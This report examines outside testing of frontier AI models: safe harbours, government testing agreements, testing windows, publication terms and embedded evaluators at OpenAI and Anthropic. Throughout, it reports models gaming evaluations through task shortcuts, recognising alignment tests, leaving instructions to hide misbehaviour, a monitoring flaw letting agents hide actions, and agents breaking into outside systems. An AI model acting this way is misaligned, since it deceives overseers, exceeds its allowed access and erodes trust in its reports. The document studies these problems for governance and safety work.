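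The stronger argument against a safe harbour is that it could be misused. A criminal can call himself a red-teamer, and an exemption from the usage policy would be worth far more to him than $1,000. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects only people who follow its rules, so a developer could still act against anyone who didn't. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event anyway, but less well for accounts, because closing one doesn't undo any help the model has already given someone in making a pathogen more dangerous. For topics like that, somebody has to check researchers before exempting them.

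Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits, instead of developers, vet researchers and give them access through their own API accounts. Each organisation would be responsible for any misuse traced to it. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. Developers would have less screening to do and could no longer turn down an individual critic. They could still choose only a few friendly organisations as partners, so Longpre and colleagues want NAIRR to help select them.

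## Voluntary testing agreements with government institutes and outside evaluators

Government institutes and a few specialist organisations get far more access from developers than researchers with free credits do. They often test a model before its release, sometimes with its safeguards off, and some of them read its raw reasoning. No law in Britain or the United States entitles them to this access. Each tester negotiates with each developer, and either side can withdraw.

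### The American and British institutes

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated both agreements to reflect its priorities, MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

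By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Neither NIST announcement mentions a minimum testing period, a list of what a developer must supply, or any power to delay a release.

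The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI gave a detailed account of what it supplies in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). From May to August 2025, the British institute tried to break the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people misuse biology. OpenAI provided:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, even a harmful one
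- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations
- the option to have some safeguards switched off, so that testers could attack the others separately

OpenAI also disabled the system that bans accounts, so the institute's testers didn't face the suspensions that worry red-teamers who use free credits. The two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked the prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. By the end, getting past all the safeguards took sophisticated techniques, and developing such an attack set off many alarms.

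CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent that July and found two new security flaws. CAISI's team could take control of the computer systems the agent was using by combining these flaws with a method for hijacking AI agents. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

These are good results, but OpenAI chose which examples to publish. In both examples, the institute helped the company fix something it had strong reasons to fix. The arrangement would come under much more strain if an institute concluded that a profitable model should stay unreleased for three months.

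### How long testers get

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days and that technology companies had pushed for 14. The order covers only models above a classified threshold that the National Security Agency sets.

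Outside testers have had similar or less time. In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to select the longest period of continuous access that any outside evaluator had before a release. OpenAI chose "more than two weeks" for its reasoning model o3, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI chose "more than three weeks" for its own model. The table converts these periods into working days, assuming that the American figures are calendar days. It also includes the 20-day minimum that Charnock and colleagues took from the EU's code of practice.

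| | Period | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| What technology companies wanted | 14 days | 10 |
| OpenAI's longest access for o3 | 2 to 3 weeks | 10 to 15 |
| Charnock and colleagues' minimum | 20 business days | 20 |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days | Up to 21 |
| Zhipu's longest access | 3 to 5 weeks | 15 to 25 |
| Earlier draft of the order | Up to 90 days | Up to 64 |

The longest period in the American order is therefore about the minimum that Charnock and colleagues consider adequate, and a company can offer a shorter one.

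In its April 2025 report on o3 and a smaller model, METR complained that it had relatively little time to test them. It used only simple software to run the models as agents, and it expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. A rushed test is therefore likely to make a model look less capable than it is, which is more dangerous than making it look more capable.

### METR and the other outside evaluators

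METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models. It produced 12 in partnership with the developer and three without company involvement. Every partnership report covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The three independent reports cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series.

METR doesn't always finish testing a partner's model before customers get it. Its report on Claude 3.7 appeared in April 2025, more than a month after the model's release. But its reports on o3 and GPT-5 came out on the day each model was released, so METR must have had those models earlier.

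Testing partners can get access that developers don't sell. OpenAI gave some of GPT-5's outside testers early checkpoints, selected results from its own tests, versions with fewer safeguards and direct access to the chain of thought, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, have used chain-of-thought access in OpenAI evaluations since GPT-5.

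An Apollo test of GPT-5.5 shows why access to a model's reasoning matters. Apollo tested whether the model would deliberately do badly if high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in 52% of these samples, the model's reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it recognised the alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, and an evaluator who saw only the answers would have had no reason to suspect this.

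Evaluators also need detailed records to catch models that cheat. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a person would need to do them. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or their scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

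OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its experiments rather than run their own. Before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it retrained them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to see what a criminal might achieve. Because few outside groups have the equipment to repeat this, OpenAI shared its methods and test records with assessors over several weeks. It changed some of the procedure on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting their other recommendations. This is a sensible use of limited computing power, but the reviewers have to trust that the company ran the experiment honestly.

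OpenAI has also started to advise evaluators on method. It asks those who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own software for running agents. This is reasonable because weaker software can make a model look less capable than it is. But it is odd for a company to help design the tests of its own models, and evaluators will need to keep running setups they chose themselves.

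### What testers may publish

Outside assessors of unreleased OpenAI models sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The company describes this as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It has published excerpts from its contracts, which classify the outputs of "non-public models" as confidential. Non-public models include any version that the public can't use on the proposed publication date. Results from a helpful-only version would presumably stay confidential after launch, because customers never get that version. Another excerpt lifts the restriction after two years, except for trade secrets.

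OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators can publish the results of tests they run on the released model without its approval. For findings from before the release, OpenAI has the final say over what goes into the system card, the document released with a model that describes its abilities and risks. METR and Apollo have published critical-minded reports under these rules, so OpenAI evidently doesn't block everything. But if it had blocked or softened a report, the evaluator might not be free to say so, because the contract defines its own terms as confidential.

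The American government now publishes even less. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped releasing its research, and that members of Congress began to ask why in August. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework that month but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for information and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

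Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a full account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers. But a list of the models the government has tested, with the number of days spent on each, would let outsiders judge whether the tests were serious without helping attackers.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, drew up a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, its access and how openly it can report. The standard could strengthen evaluators' position in negotiations, because they can point to a common rule instead of making a special request. This works only if few evaluators will accept worse terms, since otherwise a developer can choose whichever one asks for least.

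### Who pays, and in what form

METR accepts model tokens from developers but chooses not to take a fee. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, subsidised use of its models or both, though some decline it. OpenAI says no payment depends on the result.

That condition removes the most obvious conflict of interest. A milder one remains, because an assessor that depends on a developer's fees has to think about its next contract. METR has less reason to worry about contracts, but it still needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

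Free tokens can help evaluators find capabilities that they would miss on a smaller budget. When the British institute raised the budget for each attempt at a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the larger budget. At GPT-5.5's list price of $5 per million input tokens, a 100-million-token attempt would cost about $500 if nearly all the tokens were input and none were cached. Ten attempts at each of 20 such exercises would cost about $100,000. An evaluator who had to pay this would probably choose the smaller budget and report a lower score.

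Taxpayers fund the government institutes. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reports. Developers get free work from specialists in return for access to their models. CAISI, for example, found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

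Each company found faults in the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. In some of OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. Rivals are well qualified to test each other's models because they have the staff, the chips and a commercial reason to look hard for faults. They also have a reason to go easy on each other, since a company that receives a harsh report can write one in return.

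Universities and nonprofits can't make a swap like this because they have no frontier model to offer. This one also came too late to affect any release, and relations between the two companies were fragile. Shortly before the results appeared, Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service and cut off the company's ordinary access to Claude, though it said it would keep access open for safety tests.

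### Developers that stay out

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, xAI said it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous abilities before releasing its model. It has since signed an agreement with CAISI and given METR access. A company that refuses outside testing one year may therefore agree to it the next, especially once its competitors have.

Zhipu's answers are harder to interpret. It ticked the box for outside testing, but said it intended to share its model with certain independent organisations and preferred not to name them, so nobody can check whether the tests took place. The terms it described were more generous than OpenAI's, with more time and no limit on queries.

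No Chinese developer is among the five companies with announced American agreements, and none appears as a partner on METR's list of model reports. It would be surprising if one gave CAISI an unreleased model, because that would help its rivals' government assess its capabilities. NIST says the agreements are partly meant to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition".

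METR could examine the DeepSeek and Qwen models anyway because their weights were public, and the companies had no chance to shape its reports. But it could not start until the weights were released to everyone. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, a finding that it is dangerous is mostly useful for deciding what to do about the next model.

### When another government objects

Even a willing developer may not be free to share its model. In September 2026 the British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

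The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cites Politico. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before letting partners see the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports. The request may be why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but Bloomberg had earlier reported that the company gave the institute no explanation.

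The June executive order had already given American agencies first access. Participating companies let those agencies review a model before other trusted partners receive it, and the agencies help choose those partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. This can shut out a foreign institute without a formal refusal. If a developer sets aside 30 days for testing and American agencies use all 30, British testers start on the day of release.

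In October the British government announced that its institute would again be able to test leading models before release. The institute was already evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked how long this would last. He said that a country which relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident about the current models. The best-funded institute of its kind had lost access to at least one important model and then needed ministers to lobby Washington, and an outside nonprofit would have had much less to bargain with.

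### Tests that went wrong

Access also shrank for a while in the summer of 2026, after models under test reached real systems on the internet. The British institute stopped the affected cyber evaluations when it noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, paused its own after a similar discovery, according to OpenAI (2026). Anthropic temporarily halted outside cyber evaluations of its models.

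OpenAI promised to review how it identifies risky evaluations, how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and when a test must stop. It did not announce a general halt. It planned stricter conditions but had not yet set new rules. The British institute worked on GPT-6 Astra before the model's September release, which suggests that the institute's relationship with OpenAI continued after the incident.

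Stricter conditions could still make the tests less informative. The institute had given the models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had disabled the filters that block cyberattacks so it could measure the models' underlying ability. If evaluators have to work offline with every filter on, they may learn only that the filters work. They could copy common tools into a closed network, which would be somewhat less realistic, and allow live internet access only for tests that need it.

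### Whether to make testing compulsory

One objection to all these agreements is that a developer can leave. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute which depends on volunteers "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He wants governments to require independent testing. The European Commission has legal powers to test models, but Trump's order explicitly does not require developers to obtain a licence or approval before release.

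In June 2026, OpenAI called on Congress to go further and make pre-release testing by CAISI mandatory for the most powerful models, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Decoder points out that such a rule would favour large, well-funded companies and might shut Chinese open models out of the American market. These are good reasons to read the proposal carefully but not to reject it, because a requirement that applied only above a high capability threshold would affect few small companies.

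An advantage of voluntary agreements is that companies may give testers help that would be hard to require by law. OpenAI's engineers, for example, met the British testers every week and built special versions of the company's systems for them. A company that complied only because it had to might supply the model and nothing else. But a legal minimum wouldn't stop a company from offering more, and it would protect testers when relations deteriorate.

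Capacity is the more serious problem in the United States. In November 2026 CAISSI had no permanent leader, and its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House, two former officials told the Associated Press. If Congress made testing compulsory now, an office with $10 million a year would have to examine every covered model. Developers would have to wait, or the office would have to pass some models without examining them properly.

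## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Most outside testers work from their own offices with whatever the developer sends them, and they usually see a model shortly before its release. So they can miss problems that arise during training or while the developer's staff are using the model. In 2026 a few evaluators began to work inside developers, where they could read training records and internal documents and question staff. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, but the agreements OpenAI signed two months later give them much less.

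### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let three outside researchers investigate from its San Francisco offices. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom Anthropic had already given an employee's access. OpenAI gave the team two days at first, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

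OpenAI also limited the investigation to the week the agents attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months, but in less depth.

The three people had only six days, which was too little time to read the agents' records themselves, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents. Greenblatt later described the AI agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. With a longer visit, the team could have checked more of that work by hand.

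The terms for publication were better. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they point it out, so readers can see where important evidence is missing.

METR and Redwood had less freedom to publish the results of another exercise that summer. From July 21 to August 11, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. One of the flaws they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from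 the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Keeping the details of a monitoring system secret is reasonable, since they could help someone evade it, but OpenAI could have let the evaluators say how much it had removed without revealing those details.

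### The September pledges

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reports. These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models were aligned. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match this.

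Evaluators with ongoing access could follow a model from training to release and see what managers do when a test goes badly. Employee-like access would presumably let them look up information and approach staff without negotiating each request.

Six days later Anthropic announced an agreement with the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to watch models develop in training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic also promised to add other evaluators within weeks and that Accenture plans to do similar work for other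 developers.

Anthropic's promise is broader than any in OpenAI's agreements, but also vaguer. Anthropic said that it was still working out many details and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. An evaluator with full access to internal documents could still be unable to tell the public much about them.

On September 29, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". An auditor could fit that description by examining a few controls for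 a few weeks, so a company could honour the accord without giving anyone employee-like access.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. The table compares their terms with what Anthropic has said about Accenture. "Unclear" means that public accounts of the agreement do not settle the point.

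| | Accenture (at Anthropic) | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Unclear | Four months, with a team of six | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Material opened | Access comparable to an employee's | Relevant code, training data and training records; queries to checkpoints | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | A handful of models with raw chains of thought; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents | Model internals, including during training |
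| Contact with staff | Can speak directly to employees | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Researchers who can provide context | Works with OpenAI's researchers; limits unclear |
| Who pays | Anthropic | Fee unclear; OpenAI supplies tools and compute | METR takes no fee | No fee; OpenAI supplies compute, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| Who approves the team | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI | Unclear |
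| Publication and redaction | Can report incidents; other rules unclear | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Own report; OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

In many cases, OpenAI approves each member of the research team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Of the published terms, only Transluce's clearly include this power.

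Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models secretly work against the company's intentions. thezvi quotes the four claims that it will assess:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's controls.
- Demanding tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about it, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

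The third claim depends on the fourth. If a model can plan sabotage without leaving traces in its chain of thought, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence that it never tried. There is some reason to worry about this. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave future versions of itself instructions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

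Apollo needs training records to assess the first claim because a good test score can have more than one cause. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety nonprofit, gives the example of a test of whether a model resists shutdown. Without the training data and test logs, an outsider can't tell whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. A model trained that way might still resist shutdown in situations the test doesn't cover.

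OpenAI will supply the code, data and training records that Apollo needs for these questions, but only for agreed models and periods. It can withhold material for technical or security reasons, or to protect intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable. That promise is valuable, but Apollo would find it hard to catch a breach, since the most embarrassing files may also contain trade secrets.

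Apollo can publish what it finds in files more easily than what it learns from staff. It can't use what an employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer says that a manager ignored a warning from the monitors. Apollo could look for the warning in the logs, but if the conversation with the manager left no record, it would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish the engineer's account.

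METR's agreement covers less but gives it more freedom within those limits. In October METR proposed a broad survey of how a developer's agents misbehave and the worst that might plausibly result. It wanted access to code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI agreed to an assessment of its largest reinforcement learning run to date, and acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the proposal. Within that run, METR decides what to investigate and how. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitors, but haven't settled its scope.

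One very large run is a sensible place to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed, but it won't show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave across the company. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as its example. California sued OpenAI that same week, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A survey like the one METR proposed would have been a good way for an outsider to check such a claim.

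Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Its researchers will analyse the insides of models during training, help to fix unwanted behaviour and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. thezvi compares this to contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but Goodfire will be assessing systems it is helping to build.

### Transluce's terms

Transluce published the fullest account of the conditions it works under. Its job is mainly to check OpenAI's tests, rather than the models directly. After the main stage of training, OpenAI tests its models for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking" (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will examine how well these tests capture such behaviour.

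The team will have six weeks from early December, a period that includes Christmas and New Year. OpenAI will let it use a handful of models and read their raw chains of thought. OpenAI uses at least one of these models internally but has not released it. The team can also read many transcripts from earlier training and testing, along with the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. It can run some of its own tests on the models.

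OpenAI reviews team members before they start and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These checks are proper, but the same power would let OpenAI turn away a critic, and only a record of its rejections would show whether it did.

Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The report will list what Transluce requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected the conclusions. For example, if the team finds that a test misses a certain kind of lie in a released model, it might ask for training transcripts to see where the behaviour came from. If OpenAI refuses, readers will at least learn that the question remains open and why. The terms of some of OpenAI's earlier contracts with testers were confidential.

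This right discourages OpenAI from refusing but doesn't remove its veto. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, OpenAI still has the protection of a property rule, but it now has to exercise its veto in public. A company will probably refuse less often if it expects regulators and journalists to read the list of refusals.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

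The restriction on internal-only models is the more serious of the two. A developer's newest models are often its most capable, and the OpenAI agents that carried out the Hugging Face attack were running inside the company, not in a product. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on released models but badly on an unreleased one, the public will read only the result for released models.

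The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears appeals when Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions. Transluce goes first to its contact at the company, then to executives and the committee, but it can also approach the committee directly. Transluce calls the committee independent, and its members may well be willing to overrule the company's managers. Still, the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the published terms don't provide for an outside arbitrator.

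Transluce will document its working conditions under the AEF-1 standard. It also intends to return in early 2027 for about eight weeks, with broader access, to study how test results influence OpenAI's decisions to release models. Transluce and OpenAI have not finalised those details.

### Whether this is employee-like access

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint about all four agreements in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages.

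Employees can tell an evaluator which questions she has missed. Internal messages show what people thought before they knew an outsider would read them. An evaluator who sees only finished documents might read that a model passed its safety review and never learn that two engineers had argued against passing it.

Apollo's rules also make it risky for an employee to volunteer information. If someone who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The company would therefore know if that employee tried to report a problem her manager would rather keep quiet. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but that is more useful when they already know whom to ask for.

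OpenAI says there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Checkpoints, training data and source code are far more than a paying customer gets. Developers worry that evaluators will take secrets to a rival, which is a real risk when a firm such as Accenture plans to work inside several developers at once.

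The lack of standards justifies starting small and experimenting, but it is a poor reason for missing this promise, because OpenAI already knows what its employees can see. Companies often restrict their most sensitive projects to a few people, so employees don't have unlimited access either. But OpenAI could have given evaluators the same permissions as one of its own safety researchers and listed the exceptions.

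thezvi welcomes the agreements as useful work by credible groups that nobody forced OpenAI to accept, but considers them a retreat from Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked them to the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. He also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal. An assessor with a fixed list of questions about models is unlikely to discover that managers skipped a required review.

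### The dismissed researchers

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

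Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman had already publicly promised such access, and he wrote that nobody had a good answer.

The three were ostensibly dismissed for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety, according to thezvi, who leaves open whether that was justified. The researchers' account focuses on OpenAI's retreat from its promise. They could have broken a confidentiality rule and still be right that the company had promised to share more. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, outsiders would need to know what the researchers disclosed and what OpenAI had authorised them to disclose.

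The researchers have first-hand knowledge of the negotiations, but also a grievance against the company. The published terms of Transluce and Apollo support their main point, so it doesn't depend on their word. The dismissals may also affect the new assessments. An employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outside evaluators will probably be careful about what she tells the next ones, even if she is on the approved list.

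### How deep the access goes

Charnock and colleagues' access levels, which run from AL1 (the shallowest) to AL3, allow a more detailed comparison of the agreements. The levels assigned below are approximate because public descriptions of the agreements are incomplete.

| | What the evaluator can do with the models | What the evaluator can learn about them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | AL1: queries and raw chains of thought | Parts of AL3: internal tests and transcripts | About 30 working days, less holidays |
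| Apollo Research | At least AL1: queries to checkpoints | Parts of AL3: training data, reasoning traces and rewards | About 85 working days |
| METR | At least AL1: queries to checkpoints and its own experiments | Parts of AL3: transcripts and monitoring records | Unclear |
| Goodfire | Parts of AL3: model internals | Unclear | Unclear |

In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, evaluators gain more control over the model as they gain more information about it. OpenAI's agreements with the first three assessors seem to give them much more information than control. For example, the access Transluce lists doesn't include fine-tuning or activations. Transluce could read in a transcript that a model had cheated on a task, but it couldn't retrain the model to see whether the tendency persisted.

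That may be a reasonable choice for these projects, because someone reviewing the quality of OpenAI's tests needs the tests and their results more than gradients. The time limits are also generous compared with ordinary pre-release testing. Even Transluce's six weeks meet the minimum of 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues set, unless the holidays take up more than ten of the 30 working days.

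Charnock and colleagues had not found any outside evaluator using access to a closed model as deep as Goodfire's, which includes the model's internals. However, OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, another proposal from January 2026, by Brundage and colleagues, sets out four AI Assurance Levels for how far outsiders can trust the result of an audit. They range from audits of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's agreements are close to the bottom of that range because the assessments are short and OpenAI decides which models, records and people the assessors see. The access that Amodei proposed would be higher up if Anthropic delivers it, since it would be ongoing and evaluators could look for problems nobody had listed.

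Apollo thinks a truly independent assessment requires the same access to data, logs and documents as an employee has, so that it would work even if the developer tried to hide something. Its present agreement relies on OpenAI's promise not to hide anything. An assessment under that agreement can still catch honest mistakes, which are probably more common than deliberate concealment, but it gives much less protection against a company that knows about a problem and wants to release the model anyway.

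### Who should pay the evaluators

On the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, their minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds. The last condition still allows an evaluator to charge a fee.

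Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture announced a multi-year partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude so they could help clients use it. In March 2026 Accenture launched a security product that runs on Claude. It also expected its work with key AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double within a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*.

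A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. A finding that Claude is safe would be more convincing from a firm that doesn't earn money by installing it, though the evaluators at Faculty may be honest and Accenture has a reputation to protect in other industries.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, an amount nonprofits can't easily match. Anthropic's share alone averages at least $200 million a year, 20 times the budget of the US government's testing centre. The money is for building capacity, so it may cover hiring, training and tools as well as the work inside Anthropic.

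METR doesn't charge developers for its assessments and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has been discussing a role for METR in its embedded evaluations, with METR using its own funds.

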